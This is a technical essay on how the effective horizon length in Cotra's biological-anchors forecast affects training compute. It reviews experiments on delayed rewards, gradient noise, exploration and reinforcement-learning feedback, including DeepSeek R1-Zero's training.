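Much useful work comes in short pieces. Cotra guesses that models trained with short horizons could automate more than 5% of human labour, or make it much more efficient. For example, a customer service call lasts a few minutes, and a model could learn to handle one by predicting what human agents said in recorded calls. The horizon is probably even shorter than the call, because much of the task is producing sensible English, which a model learns token by token, and the right reply often depends only on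 what the customer has just said.

Longer tasks may also allow quick feedback if somebody can judge the early steps. Adults praise children for doing homework and brushing their teeth, so the children don't have to wait decades for feedback on these habits. A model could imitate experts or learn from human ratings of individual actions. If judging an action is easier than choosing one, a small model could learn to rate actions from relatively few human examples and then rate the larger model's actions millions of times.

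A model could also build long decisions out of short steps. Someone who sells a company can usually explain the decision as a chain of simple judgments about the offer, the company's value and its prospects. The model could learn to make such judgments separately, combine many of them into a decision, and then train to reach the same decision directly. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search in this way.

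Skills learned on short problems sometimes carry over to long ones. For example, a model that has worked out the rules of arithmetic from small numbers can apply them to larger ones. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports recent experiments with puzzles and web navigation in which agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer and harder ones without further training.

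The long-range part of a task may also be simple. In Cotra's example, a model controls a body with many muscles and gets a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 timesteps. Learning to move is complicated, but it gives quick feedback. Learning to keep going left takes 10,000 timesteps per data point, but there is very little to learn. If the model needs N short data points and M long ones, the average length is

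(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With a million short data points and a hundred long ones, the average length is about two timesteps. Cotra suggests that OpenAI Five may be a real example, because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy, and it may have needed relatively few examples to learn the strategy. The comparison is rough, since nobody knows how to measure what share of a network's capacity goes into each skill.

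Some tasks take a long time but don't require the model to act the whole time. An investor may wait years to learn whether a company succeeds, but choosing the company takes only days. Simulating the years of waiting should take much less computation than running the model for years. Cotra expected these methods to take time to develop, and thought they were more likely to bring horizons down to a few minutes by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

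### Averaging over many timescales

A transformative model would probably learn some things from feedback after a second and others from feedback after a year. The formula takes a single value of H, an average that depends heavily on the rare long data points. If 1% of data points last a year and the rest last a second, the average is 3.7 days, more than 300,000 times as long as the short ones.

Cotra describes three views of the mixture. The first is that predicting text and other data teaches a model nearly everything it needs, so a little further training is enough for longer tasks and the horizon stays short. The second is that some fixed share of the data, perhaps 1% or 10%, must consist of long data points, which then account for most of the training compute. The third is a compromise in which long data points are necessary, but the longer ones are rarer.

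The compromise has a simple model, with ten timescales running from 1 second to 10, 100 and so on up to a billion. A fraction q of the data points belongs to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of what is left belongs to the next, and the last timescale takes everything that remains. The average length is then

H = q × [1 + 10(1 − q) + 10²(1 − q)² + … + 10⁸(1 − q)⁸] + 10⁹(1 − q)⁹

Cotra gives the results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8. The other two rows apply the same formula, and the last column uses the short version of Cotra's compute formula.

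| q | Share of data points lasting a billion seconds | Effective horizon | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 7 | 4.4 years | 9 × 10^38 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 512 | 25 days | 1.4 × 10^37 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes | 6 × 10^33 |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds | 6 × 10^31 |

The behaviour changes around q = 0.9, where each timescale has a tenth as many data points as the one before, but each data point is ten times as long, so all the timescales contribute about equally to the compute needed. At q = 0.8, the longest data points still account for more than half of all the experience, although only one data point in two million is that long. The model is too simple to predict q, but it shows that even if nearly all data points are short, the rare long ones can account for much of the compute.

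Cotra began the investigation favouring the view that long data points dominate, but ended it very uncertain. Differing intuitions about this question seemed to be an important reason why the people she had talked to disagreed about when transformative AI will arrive.

### Long data points for a genome

Another of the six estimation methods, the genome anchor, assumes that long data points are unavoidable but that a model needs relatively few of them. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far too few to specify every synapse in a brain, so evolution searched among compact sets of instructions for building one. Researchers might be able to do the same. Cotra gives this model 750 million parameters, the same F of 10^16, and data points of 1 to 32 years, averaging about five. The median estimate is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the figure for a brain-sized network with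 long data points.

Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a model. It would perform millions of FLOP per parameter at each timestep, whereas ordinary networks perform 1 to 100. Cotra found it more plausible to use the genome to estimate how many long data points an ordinary network would need. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, a model with 750 million parameters needs about 21 billion data points, or one for every 30,000 that the brain-sized network needs. If one in 30,000 of the brain-sized network's data points lasted five and a half years, its average horizon would increase by about an hour and a half. The genome anchor would then be equivalent to training an ordinary network with a medium horizon.

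Cotra uses the video game example again to argue against both readings. If the size of a mouse's genome determined the number of data points, training the game-learning model would have cost only a few million dollars, and someone should already have trained it. But this calculation assumes one data point per parameter, while the earlier one used the scaling formula, which gives about 22 per parameter. With the formula applied to both, the genome version costs about $77 million, compared with $200 million for the original. The lack of such a model in 2020 is therefore weaker evidence against the genome anchor than Cotra suggests.

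### Does GPT-3 have a horizon of one token or 2,048?

Readers of the forecast have disagreed about how to apply the horizon to GPT-3. Some treat the horizon as a property of training, so they count each token as one data point, lasting about a third of a subjective second.

The other side regards the horizon as a property of the task the finished model performs. On this view, GPT-3 can do tasks with horizons up to its window of 2,048 tokens, about 11 minutes of reading, and its training contained about 146 million examples of that length. The main argument for this view is that summarizing an article and working as a personal assistant should become possible at different dates, even if both depend on the same kind of text prediction. If H describes only the training method, the formula has no obvious term for the difficulty of the task.

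Cotra's definition fits the first view better, because it concerns how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model helps. The report also puts the horizon for learning grammatical and vaguely sensible English closer to one token than to several minutes. But a footnote applies the term to tasks as well, describing GPT-3's horizon "on downstream tasks" as relatively short. The report usually assumes that a model trains directly on the task it will perform, in which case the two meanings coincide. They differ when a model first learns to predict text and then needs only a little training for its job.

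Whether a data point is a token or a window doesn't change how much compute GPT-3's training took, but it matters when a forecaster uses GPT-3 to predict the compute other models will need. For a model of GPT-3's size, Cotra's formula with K = 1,700 gives 1.7 trillion data points. That is less than six times the number of tokens GPT-3 processed, but over 11,000 times the number of windows, so this K is evidently based on tokens. Counting windows would make K about 2,000 times smaller, and the brain-sized network with 32-second data points would need 10^29 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^32. Combining a K based on tokens with an H based on windows would count the length of the window twice.

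### From tokens to year-long data points

A larger assumption is that a law based mostly on short data points holds for long ones. The formula gives the brain-sized network 6.5 × 10^14 data points whether each lasts a second or a year. At Cotra's reading speed, a year of experience contains about 100 million tokens, so a year-long data point could teach the network far more than a token does. Or it could provide a much noisier training signal, if it gives only one result at the end.

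Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* reviews the evidence on whether training compute is proportional to the horizon, with the same exponent for model size on every task. It reaches a conclusion that its author calls weak. Some theory supports the hypothesis. In reinforcement learning, the variance of gradient estimates grows with the horizon, and reducing it takes proportionally more samples. Experiments have given very different exponents for how the best amount of data grows with model size, but the author suspects many of these are wrong, because Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for language was wrong too.

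The review's stronger objection is a practical one, that using the full length of a task as H may overestimate the compute needed for training. Running a company has a feedback loop of months or years, up to eight orders of magnitude longer than the loop for balancing a pole on one's hand. But people who learn to run a company probably get most of their feedback much sooner, and already have many of the skills they need. A model could also train on easier versions of a task first, or learn most of what it needs from text. Epoch suggests dividing training into phases, each with its own horizon, but nobody knows how to divide a task like running a company. In a comment on the review, its author recommends keeping a broad range of horizons, as Cotra does, and leaning towards the shorter ones.

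*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), a shorter calculation based on Cotra's work, has no separate horizon. It compares each forward pass with one second of brain activity and assumes that a model can build long plans by repeating such steps. The length of a step doesn't limit how late feedback can arrive. Rare or poor feedback changes the constants in a task's scaling law, so the task needs more data points of the same size. The paper estimates that a model would need between 10^12 and 10^26 data points to match everything a brain can do in a second. The uncertainty about feedback is no smaller, but it now affects the number of data points rather than their length. Hilton and colleagues later measured how the horizon affects these constants in a toy task.

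### What changed with the Chinchilla result

If data should grow in proportion to parameters, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, α is 1 instead of 0.8. In his comment on nostalgebraist's post, Jacob Hilton worked out the effect for a transformative model 100,000 times larger than existing ones. It would need 100,000 times as much data as they do, rather than 100,000^0.8 = 10,000 times as much. Training would therefore take ten times as much compute as Cotra had estimated, which Hilton thought would move the forecast date a few years later.

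The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a similar correction. A network with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need 6 × 10^15 data points, about nine times the 6.5 × 10^14 from Cotra's formula. The correction is the same for all three ranges, because H multiplies the number of data points from the scaling law.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, replied that the result ought to bring transformative AI closer. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown how to reach any given performance with less compute, so a smaller model might now be good enough. nostalgebraist agreed about the real world but pointed out that the forecast bases its number of parameters on the brain's computing power and keeps it the same when training improves. A discovery that makes small models better can therefore still move the forecast date later. nostalgebraist also noted that Cotra had given substantial probability to exponents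 of 1 and above from the start, so the result matters less to the forecast than the tenfold difference suggests.

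## Experiments on how delayed reward changes the data needed

In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to the effective horizon length. Researchers can test parts of this assumption by measuring how noisy the feedback is on different tasks, or by changing only how far ahead the algorithm looks for rewards on a single task.

### The gradient noise scale

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, compared tasks by their gradient noise scale. They mostly used a simplified version:

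noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

The noise scale is tr(Σ)/|G|². G is the true gradient, averaged over all the data, and |G| is its length. Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients from single data points, and its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of their components. If a program averages the gradients from B independent data points, the expected squared error of that average, as a fraction of |G|², is the noise scale divided by B. The noise scale is therefore roughly the number of data points a program must average before the gradient's direction becomes reliable.

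Measuring the noise scale doesn't require knowing the true gradient. The average squared length of a batch's gradient is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations, which can be solved for |G|² and tr(Σ). If the average is 101 for single data points and 2 for batches of 100, then |G|² is 1, tr(Σ) is 100, and the noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², is 100.

In theory, a step on a batch as large as the noise scale achieves half the improvement that a noiseless gradient would allow. A batch a tenth of that size achieves 9%, and one ten times as large achieves 91%. Smaller batches therefore need less data but more steps. At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of both steps and data points. McCandlish and colleagues found this size by training models with many batch sizes and tuning the learning rate separately for each. The table gives averages over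 training.

| Task | Unit | Noise scale | Critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying handwritten digits | image | 900 | 200 |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | image | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Predicting the next token | token | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Seven Atari games | frame | 1,000–20,000 | 400–8,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | frame | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Dota 2, five against five | frame | 24 million | over 8 million (estimate) |

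The noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to distinguish Atari from Dota 2, but not to detect a doubling of the data requirement.

McCandlish and colleagues had expected sparse rewards and long time horizons to raise the noise scale, and the high values for Dota 2 fit this. But Dota 2 differs from the Atari games in many other ways, and they attributed the gap between its two versions to the greater variety of situations in the full game. We therefore can't tell from the table how much of the noise comes from delayed rewards.

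The total amount of data needed depends on the number of training steps as well as the noise scale. The noise scale was roughly a thousand times as high for Dota 2 as for Atari, but the number of steps did not increase by as much. Most of the additional data went into larger batches, which many machines can process in parallel.

More feedback per data point should lower the noise scale, and it did for networks trained on photographs of house numbers. The noise scale was 4,000 pictures for a network that classified the photographs and 2 for one that learned to reproduce the whole picture. Their critical batch sizes were closer, at 500 and 40.

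A task's noise scale rises during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise stays about the same. For next-token prediction, the noise scale started at about 1,000 tokens, far below its average of 150,000. For ImageNet, it reached hundreds of thousands of images, and even millions, at the end of training. Larger language models had higher noise scales only because they reached a lower loss. *OpenGNS* (2026), a collection of newer measurements, supports this explanation, and *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size of a language model with a billion parameters also rose during training. The noise scale also depends on the learning rate. When McCandlish and colleagues reduced the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the noise scale rose by the same factor, so only well-tuned runs are comparable.

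### The ranking depends on the unit

In the table's units, the full version of Dota 2 has a higher noise scale than text, and text has a higher one than ImageNet. Counting text in sequences and Dota 2 in matches reverses this order. The language model read text in sequences of 20 tokens, so 150,000 tokens make 7,500 sequences. If a frame is one timestep and a match has 20,000 timesteps, 24 million frames make 1,200 matches. ImageNet's noise scale is still 30,000 pictures.

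This conversion assumes that the tokens in a sequence, or the frames in a match, provide as much information as independent ones. McCandlish and colleagues tested the assumption for text by varying both the number of sequences and their length. The noise scale and the critical batch size depended mainly on the total number of tokens, which supports counting tokens rather than longer stretches of text. But most of their sequences were so short that the result is weak evidence about GPT-3's windows of 2,048 tokens, in which a model can repeat the same mistake many times. In games, neighbouring frames are even more alike. A batch of 24 million frames from 1,200 complete matches would probably give a noisier gradient than the same number of frames from many more matches.

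### Digits with an artificial horizon

Hilton and colleagues varied only the horizon length and kept the task the same, so they didn't have to compare different tasks. At each timestep, a program receives a random handwritten digit, classifies it, and immediately gets 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its answer doesn't affect later digits, so the program would learn fastest if each answer were credited only with its own score.

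The researchers deliberately made this harder by having the algorithm also credit each answer with the points for later digits, reduced by the discount rate γ. The answer has no effect on those points, but the algorithm treats them as if it might. Because each answer's actual reward arrives immediately, the experiment isolates how looking too far ahead for rewards affects the amount of data needed.

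The researchers set the discount rate from a horizon length h:

γ = 1 − 2 / (h + 1)

At h = 1, γ is 0 and each answer gets credit only for its own point. The longest horizon was h = 256, with γ at about 0.992. OpenAI Five's horizon is measured as 1 / (1 − γ) timesteps, which is about half of h for long horizons. Its usual horizon of 1,350 timesteps therefore corresponds to an h of about 2,700, more than ten times the longest horizon in the digit experiment.

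To see how much noise the later points add, write out the credit for one answer:

own point + γ × next point + γ² × the point after that + …

A second network learns the average of this sum, and the algorithm subtracts it, leaving only random variation from the later points. Because the digits are independent, the variances of the later points add up to γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … times the variance of a single point. This series equals γ² / (1 − γ²), or (h + 1/h − 2) / 4 in terms of h.

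The covariance matrix of the gradient is then approximately

Σ + Π (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise that would remain even if the algorithm credited each answer correctly. It comes from the random choice of digits and from the different answers the program tries. Π determines how much noise the wrongly credited points add. Neither depends on h. At h = 1, the expression in brackets is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so only Σ remains, as expected when each answer gets credit only for its own point. At h = 256, the expression is just over 254. Once h is large, 1/h hardly matters, so each further timestep of horizon adds about the same amount of variance.

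The additional noise leaves the average gradient unchanged, so a larger batch can compensate for it. If the variance doubles, the program needs twice as many data points per step, and twice as many in total. Integrated over training, this gives

timesteps needed ≈ a + b × h

where a is the data the task needs in any case and b is the additional data for each timestep of horizon. Both depend on the network and on the accuracy it has to reach.

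Suppose a is a million timesteps and b is 10,000. Raising h from 10 to 100 then increases the requirement from 1.1 million to 2 million, so a horizon ten times longer doesn't double it. Raising h from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the requirement from 11 million to 101 million, an almost proportional increase.

The derivation is only a sketch for the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, while the experiments used a more elaborate one. The derivation's most important assumption is that timesteps are independent, which is true of the digits but not of a game.

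### What a longer horizon cost

Hilton and colleagues trained networks with about 60,000 to 30 million parameters at ten different horizon lengths, for 2^25 (about 34 million) timesteps each. They then counted the timesteps each network needed to reach a 1% error rate. This count was close to a fixed number plus an amount proportional to the horizon length, as the theory predicts.

The fit was worse for short horizons and for the larger networks. At the shortest horizons, lengthening the horizon reduced the number of timesteps needed. The researchers suspect that their settings caused this, perhaps the learning-rate schedule or the way the algorithm rescaled rewards. The measurements are therefore better evidence for a steady increase in the timesteps needed at long horizons than for the exact size of the fixed part.

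The paper's formulas for the best training length at each model size imply that a network with 100,000 parameters should train on about 11 million digits at h = 1 and 29 million at h = 256. The data requirement grows by a factor of only about 2.5 while the horizon grows by a factor of 256. If the requirement rises in a straight line between these two points, the part that grows with the horizon equals the fixed part when h is about 164. This is a rough calculation, because networks trained for their best length don't necessarily reach the same accuracy at every horizon. For a network with nearly a million parameters, the data requirement grows by a factor of almost five, but that figure relies on a training length about three times longer than any run in the experiment.

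### A factor of 2,000 between digits and Dota 2

Hilton and colleagues also studied the one-on-one version of Dota 2 and three simpler video games. Game scores don't improve as smoothly as a language model's loss. An early gain of ten points may be harder or much easier than the next ten. They therefore rated each program by the least compute any network of the same design would need to reach its score, and worked out the best network size for each amount of training compute.

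With more compute, the best network size grew at nearly the same rate for Dota 2 as for digits at h = 1. But a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training compute on Dota 2. According to the fitted formulas, a network with 100,000 parameters needed about 6,000 times as many timesteps, or 69 billion timesteps of Dota 2 compared with 11 million digits. The factor is larger for timesteps because the digit network does about three times as much arithmetic per parameter at each timestep.

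The researchers consider differences in horizon a plausible reason for such gaps, but the digit experiment alone wouldn't predict one this large. If the straight line for the 100,000-parameter network continued to OpenAI Five's horizon, an h of 2,700, training would need about 17 times as much data as at h = 1. A longer horizon may well add more noise in Dota 2, where situations vary more and rewards differ greatly in size, but the game also requires a program to learn much more than ten digits.

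Hilton and colleagues also think of the horizon more broadly, as how long rewards take to follow the actions the program is currently learning, with the discount rate setting only an upper limit. A beginner at Dota 2 learns mostly from what happens in the next few seconds. As it improves, the skills it still lacks may have slower feedback, so the horizon could lengthen during training even if the discount rate stays the same.

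### Cotra's multiplier after the experiment

For Cotra's forecast, a fixed part in the data requirement means that longer horizons need less data than proportionality implies. The data needed becomes nearly proportional to the horizon only when the part that grows with the horizon is much larger than the fixed part. Hilton and colleagues don't know whether this happens in any realistic task.

The study gives some support to treating the horizon as a multiplier. In theory, once h is large, a longer horizon raises the amount of data needed by about the same factor for every model size, so the exponent of the scaling law stays the same. But in the digit experiment, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.80 at h = 1 and only to the power 0.66 at h = 256. The researchers attribute this partly to training runs that were too short for the larger networks. If the difference were real,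 long horizons would increase the data needed by a larger factor for large models than for small ones. A single multiplier would then underestimate the data needed for a brain-sized model, which is about ten million times larger than any network in the digit experiment.

Analyses of language models that act over many steps also find that longer tasks add noise. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) finds that, under its assumptions, when one final reward adjusts every action in an episode, the variance of the gradient grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. But the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that length alone does not determine the variance, which also depends on how the effects of different actions are correlated and on what the algorithm subtracts from the reward. Two tasks of equal length can therefore need very different amounts of data.

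The digit experiment also leaves out two problems that Cotra's multiplier should cover. Its program receives a reward at every timestep, so rewards are never sparse. It also can't get stuck in a part of the task with nothing to gain, so it needs no exploration. Both problems could push the data needed for a realistic long task back above the straight-line estimate, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

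### Finding the first reward

Exploration can require far more data than credit assignment. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) uses a task in which only one exact sequence of actions succeeds, with no feedback along the way. With A possible actions at each of L steps, random attempts take A^L episodes on average to succeed once. Two actions and 20 steps take about a million episodes, and doubling the length to 40 steps raises that to about a trillion. If the program also learned after ten steps whether it was on the right path, the 20-step task would take only about 2,000 episodes, a thousand for each half.

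Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. But common tests are usually much easier. They worked out every possible situation in 155 simplified game environments with 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of them, a program could play perfectly by always choosing the action that would lead to the best average result if all later moves were random. PPO, a widely used algorithm similar to the ones in the digit and Dota 2 experiments, learned to play perfectly within five million timesteps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

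Laidlaw and colleagues use "effective horizon" to mean roughly how many steps ahead a program must search before random play is good enough to rank its options. This is different from Cotra's multiplier. In Laidlaw and colleagues' theory, the data requirement grows exponentially with the effective horizon, which is usually much smaller than the length of the task. The horizon can also shrink if researchers add shaped rewards or start from a program that has already learned from human play. The length of a task is therefore a poor guide to how much data is needed to explore it.

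Sparse rewards are a problem even for models that start with a lot of knowledge. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on household tasks described in text. Fewer than 27% of its attempts completed the task. When only complete success was rewarded, an attempt that got most of the way earned no more than one that achieved nothing. Giving credit for intermediate milestones improved results by 26% to 74% over the usual method, with larger gains on longer tasks.

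### When more data does not help

Noise averages out if a program gets enough data, but systematic errors don't. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from fixed recordings. Their simulated robots had to rearrange eight cubes, solve two button puzzles or steer a humanoid body through a giant maze. The largest dataset for each task had a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual size. A transition is one timestep, made up of the situation before it, the action and the situation after it. On the cube and button tasks, a billion transitions make up about ten million short behaviours or a million longer recordings, so the size of the dataset depends on the unit.

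The researchers tested four standard methods on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely with the eight cubes. Their success rates often stopped improving far below 100%, even with more data. The researchers also tried one method with networks up to 35 times larger, with as many as 591 million parameters. These helped somewhat on some tasks but didn't solve the problem.

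The recordings contained the necessary skills, since the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using recordings made in the same way. To find out whether the length of the tasks caused the problem, Park and colleagues built a simple test resembling a combination lock. The program chooses between two actions in each of a series of states. The right one moves it forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data covered all the states evenly, so the program didn't have to explore.

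One version of the algorithm learned the value of each state from its own prediction for the next state. Any error in that prediction passed to the state before it, and so on back to the start. The other version added up the rewards over 64 steps before relying on a prediction. In a lock with 4,096 states, the first version has a chain of about 4,096 predictions and the second has a chain of 64.

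As the researchers lengthened the lock from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step version got worse much faster than the 64-step version. Its consecutive predictions agreed with each other about as well as the 64-step version's did, but they were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates hardly helped. Park and colleagues can't rule out that other settings would have worked, but they argue that finding them could take an impractical amount of compute.

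In the digit experiment, the algorithm added up the later rewards directly, so a longer horizon added noise, which more data could offset. In the combination lock, the algorithm used its own predictions instead, and the main problem was accumulated bias. Cotra's multiplier describes the effect of noise better than the effect of bias. If a method's success rate levels off at 20% however much data it gets, no multiplier can give the amount of data needed to reach 90%.

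On the robot tasks, shortening the horizon worked better than adding data or parameters. The researchers shortened it by using actual rewards over several steps, as in the lock, and by splitting the program into one part that chose intermediate goals and another that carried them out. Using actual rewards often raised the highest success rate a method could reach. Splitting the program helped on other tasks and was necessary for any success with the eight cubes. Only their own method, SHARSA, which does both, got useful results on all four tasks, though it didn't master them all even with a billion transitions.

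These results come from idealized tasks, in which the program received exact positions instead of camera images. The program also learned from fixed recordings, whereas one that generates its own data can correct some errors by trying out what it has learned. Using actual rewards over several steps has the drawback of assuming that the recorded behaviour was nearly optimal over those steps.

*Transitive RL* (2025) shortens the chain by working out the value of a long route from the values of two shorter ones, and each of those from two shorter ones still. A route of 1,024 steps then needs ten rounds of halving instead of about a thousand links. The method often did better than earlier ones on robot tasks of more than 1,000 steps. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) presents a later version that also adds up rewards over several steps. On three long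 tasks, this version performed best of the methods compared when it added up rewards over 25 steps or more. For forecasters, this means that a new algorithm can make a long task easier to learn from the same recordings.

Training on distant goals can also harm a program's performance on near ones. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) varied the distance of the training goals but kept the test the same. In the test, a planner gave each program a series of correct intermediate goals, always the same distance ahead. Programs that learned by imitation got worse at reaching these nearby goals when their training goals were further away. Programs trained by reinforcement learning declined less, by an amount that depended on the algorithm. The decline didn't follow distance in a simple way, and the paper concludes that distance alone could not explain it.

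## Reasoning models: one reward for thousands of tokens

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, before it answers. It first learns to predict text, with feedback on every token. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a complete solution may earn only one reward. The amount of text per piece of feedback can therefore grow ten-thousandfold during one model's training.

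### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic with answers that a program can check, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone. They called the result R1-Zero. (R1 itself went through several further stages.)

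For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the correct one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code on a set of tests. A second reward, with the same weight, goes to solutions that set out the working and the answer in the required format, but neither reward depends on the quality of the working.

The model writes 16 complete solutions to each problem, called rollouts. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the solutions differ. The program then compares the rewards within the group:

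score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Ignoring format, suppose four of the 16 solutions are right and earn 1 point each. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one solution is right, it scores +3.87 and the others −0.26. Training then makes all the tokens in a rollout more probable if its score is positive and less probable if it is negative.

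OpenAI Five made up for missing rewards by predicting the reward still to come. DeepSeek did without such predictions because the network that makes them is usually about as large as the model itself, and because it is hard to learn from final results alone whether a half-finished solution will succeed. The group average partly replaces these predictions, since it shows how hard the problem is for the model. But it is the same for every token of a rollout, so it can't show where a solution went wrong.

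Each update used 512 rollouts from 32 problems. The researchers made 10,400 updates, or 1.6 passes over their problems. They capped each rollout at 32,768 tokens and doubled the cap after about 8,200 updates. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

These settings allow several answers to the question of how many data points R1-Zero had.

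| Unit | Number |
|---|---|
| Different problems | about 208,000 |
| Problems, counting repeats | 332,800 |
| Rollouts | 5.3 million |
| Tokens, if a rollout averages 5,000 | 27 billion |

The figure of 5,000 tokens is an assumption. The mathematics solutions that DeepSeek later collected to train R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens, and R1-Zero's solutions were shorter at the start of training than at the end. Epoch AI counts each timestep of a game as a data point, so it would presumably count each token here, even though the model receives only one reward per rollout.

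At 6 FLOP per active parameter for learning from a token and 2 for writing it, 27 billion tokens come to 8 × 10^21 FLOP, about a quarter of one percent of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that the same rule gives for pretraining. (The estimate leaves out some smaller costs, such as comparing the model with an earlier version of itself.)

### How much one reward can tell

A right-or-wrong reward carries little information if the outcome was predictable. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the average information is

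bits per reward = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This peaks at 1 bit when the success rate is 50%. The table also gives the share of groups that contain both right and wrong solutions.

| Success rate | Bits per reward | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The values for 90% and 99% are the same as for 10% and 1%.

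If all the solutions in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. The model generates eight or sixteen long solutions and learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, the model generates an average of a million tokens for each correct solution.

A label would help much more at this stage, because it gives the right answer instead of ruling out a wrong one. If a model assigns equal probability to each of 100,000 possible next tokens, a label showing the correct token provides 16.6 bits, by the cross-entropy formula for language models. Feedback on only whether the model's guess was right provides 0.0002 bits on average. If the model already gives the correct token a probability of one half, the label and the feedback provide one bit each.

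### The case for calling it inefficient

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the information available per token in pretraining and reinforcement learning. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and for most of pretraining the next token provides about 3 bits of new information.

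For reinforcement learning, Ord assumes rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens, since DeepSeek's first R1 used about 12,000 on an AIME problem and a later version used 23,000. One right-or-wrong reward then gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. Tasks that take a person hours need far longer rollouts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read. o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. Ord guesses that such a task takes a million tokens of output, so the reward gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

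Ord puts the overall loss of information at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. His inputs give a larger factor, since 3 bits divided by these amounts is 30,000 to 3 million. But 3 bits per token is probably too high for pretraining. As a check, Ord divides the storage in GPT-4's parameters, at about 30 bits each, by its training tokens and again gets 3 bits per token. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) cites research that found networks can store only about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept at most 0.2 bits per token, which narrows the gap to between 2,000 and 200,000. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that most of a language model's prediction loss is unavoidable, so much of the information in the tokens doesn't help predict new text.

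If reinforcement learning conveys so little information, very few parameters should be enough to store what a model learns from it. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and adds the product of two narrow matrices to each parameter matrix. In the smallest version, called rank 1, the narrow matrices are a single column and a single row. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, this leaves only 3 million to train.

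The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each. At one bit per rollout, the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, so the rank-1 version had almost ten trainable parameters for every bit. After they tuned the learning rate separately for each version, the rank-1 version matched the accuracy of training all 8 billion parameters. Larger runs with another model gave similar results. When the researchers trained on large sets of written-out answers, with a target at every token, the small versions fell behind once they had apparently reached their capacity.

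The argument predicts this contrast. But the contrast doesn't measure how many bits the model absorbed, and there might be other reasons why a small adjustment is enough for these problems.

The limit of about one bit also follows from how the update is computed. The update from one rollout is a direction multiplied by a score. The direction makes that rollout more probable, and it depends only on the model and the text it generated, so it can be computed without any information about what the task rewards. All the update's information about the task must therefore come from the score, and a score with only two possible values holds at most one bit. By this count, R1-Zero's whole training conveyed at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

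Thinking Machines Lab limits the claim to methods of this kind. An algorithm that also learned to predict what happens during a task, such as the output of a program it has run, could learn much more from each episode.

### Why a few bits can be enough

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose fivefold with less than a megabyte of feedback. Ord allows for this, noting that a limit on the information a model receives doesn't show how much it learns or how valuable that learning is. Feedback on whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty web comment rarely is.

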